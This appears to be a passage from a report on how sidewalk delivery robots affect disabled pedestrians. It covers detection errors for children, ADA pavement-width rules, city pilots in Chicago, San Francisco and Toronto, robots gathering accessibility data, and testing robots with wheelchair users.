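The gap between how often a detector misses adults and children in single images can shrink or grow over a whole encounter. Suppose a detector misses 25% of adults and 45% of children in any one image. If its errors were independent, it would miss an adult in five images running about 0.1% of the time and a child about 1.8% of the time, almost 19 times as often. But the errors are not independent. A child half hidden behind a parked car is half hidden in all five images, so the true chance of missing her in all of them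 is higher.

One of the better arguments for obstacle models is that they make skin tone and clothing matter much less. A laser scanner that stops the robot for any solid shape does not have to recognise that shape as a person first. The scanner still has to be mounted low enough to detect a small child, and the robot still treats someone who needs the ramp as a fixed object.

### What disability law requires

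In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires cities to make their services accessible, and a federal appeals court ruled in *Barden v. Sacramento* (2002) that this includes pavements. Private businesses that serve the public also have duties under the act. McClure (2026), in *The Biggest Issues With Delivery Robots Are Exactly What You'd Think*, raises the possibility that robots blocking a pavement breach the ADA. If a robot blocks a ramp for thirty seconds, it is less clear whether the company that put it there or the city that let it operate would be responsible.

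The ADA's design standards call for a clear width of at least 0.915 m along an accessible route, and the US Access Board's 2023 guidelines for public pavements raise that to 1.22 m. If a robot 0.5 m wide stops at the edge of a 1.22 m path, it leaves 0.72 m, which is too narrow under either standard. To leave 0.915 m beside the robot, the path would need to be about 1.4 m wide, or 2.3 m if the robot stops in the middle.

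These standards only cover how cities build pavements, so a robot that leaves too little room may not break them. A city could still write the same figure into its robot permits. An operator could then mark every stretch where a stopped robot would leave too little room, and every stretch its robots should not enter if someone in a wheelchair is coming the other way. A robot needs only a good map and an obstacle model to follow that rule.

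Laws that class delivery robots as pedestrians settle whether the robots may use the pavement at all. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) counted ten states, plus Washington, D.C., that explicitly allowed them. McClure says more than 20 states class them as pedestrians.

A duty to give way, like Pennsylvania's, is hard to enforce. Vassallo's robot would have breached such a duty in the 70 trials where people were on course to pass first but let it go ahead. Nobody collided with it, and a log of near misses would probably contain few of those trials. To find them, an inspector would have to calculate who would have passed first if neither had changed course, as the researchers did.

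Complaints are an alternative if someone collects them. After a delivery robot bumped into a woman from behind in Philadelphia, she could not find out which agency, if any, was responsible for recording the collision, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026).

### Chicago, San Francisco and Toronto

Chicago allows delivery robots under a pilot programme that the mayor introduced to the city council in 2022. CBS News reports that the city licensed Coco in November 2024, that Serve started in September 2025, and that the pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council acts. The city's transport department wanted to learn whether robots can replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

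That is a good test, but the public has little information about how well the robots meet it. In the spring of 2026, IBTimes Singapore noted that the city had not published counts of complaints, near misses or collisions. Residents have turned to petitions and surveys instead. One petition to pause the pilot grew from about 800 signatures in late 2025 to around 4,400 by the following June. Alderman Daniel La Spata reported that 83% of the people surveyed in his ward firmly opposed the robots, and in February he proposed a ban there, according to ZDNet Korea. He had invited anyone with a view to respond, so people who disliked the robots were probably more likely to answer. By June, the robots were banned from two small areas of the city.

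San Francisco restricts the robots to less busy parts of the city, and Toronto has banned them from its pavements since 2021, according to MyJoyOnline. San Francisco's rule keeps robots away from crowds, where they are most likely to freeze or push people aside. It does not protect a wheelchair user on a quiet street, where the pavement may be narrow and broken and nobody is nearby to help her. Toronto's ban protects her too, but it also rules out whatever the robots might have done for people who find it hard to go out.

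### How robots can widen access

People who cannot easily carry shopping, or who are housebound in icy weather, may gain a good deal from cheap delivery. Food Logistics' *Food Delivery Robots Pulled From College Campus After Concerns of Mobility* reports that Starship has made this argument for its own robots. A human courier can bring the same meal, and can carry it up steps that stop a robot, so the benefit of robots depends on whether they make delivery cheaper or available in more places.

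Robots can also collect information that helps people get around. Coco's robots now report obstacles, such as badly parked scooters, to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people (Gioino, 2026, *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*). The service began in Helsinki and runs in four US cities, and users can mark an obstacle as gone (Tu, *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*). The feed would be even more useful if it included the robots' own positions.

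A missing ramp, or a car parked across one, stops a wheeled delivery robot much as it stops a wheelchair, so robots can collect data on where pavements are inaccessible. That data could outlast the delivery companies. IBTimes Singapore describes robots in Burleson, Texas, that surveyed pavements for accessibility about three times as fast as human surveyors. But the New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center found that, apart from a pilot in Hoboken designed to gather accessibility data, delivery pilots did not appear to store and share data about pavements.

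Some cities report little conflict. Santa Monica has 50 to 100 Coco robots, and the official who runs its programme told Tu that complaints are infrequent. That may be because the robots behave well there, because people do not know whom to call, or because those who find the pavement difficult have stopped using it.

The robots are also far from the worst barrier that disabled pedestrians face. Camron Bridgford, who worked on a pilot in four cities, told Tu that missing pavements, poor ramps and bad maintenance were the biggest structural problems. Many of the conflicts described here would disappear on wide, well-kept pavements, and robots do the most harm where there was already little room.

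### Testing with the people most at risk

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal these problems, because the people affected are a small share of those a robot meets. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair or scooter, and a robot blocks 10% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else, it blocks about 0.15% of all pedestrians. An engineer who looked only at that overall figure would conclude that the robot rarely blocks anyone, even though it blocks wheelchair and scooter users 100 times as often as other pedestrians.

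Waiting for enough chance encounters is also slow. A robot that met 4,000 pedestrians would meet about 20 wheelchair or scooter users, and even if it blocked none of them, its true blocking rate could still be as high as 14%. Engineers could get that many encounters in an afternoon by inviting wheelchair users to a test site, and they could repeat the difficult ones, such as a robot waiting at a ramp when the lights change.

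People who know the difficulties first-hand can also change what engineers decide to build. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robots Could Clear Snow, Assist at Crosswalks, Monitor Sidewalks for Traffic* describes how researchers brought disabled people and roboticists together to design robots for public spaces. The participants' ideas went well beyond delivery and included robots that clear snow, act as crossing guards or warn of a blocked path.
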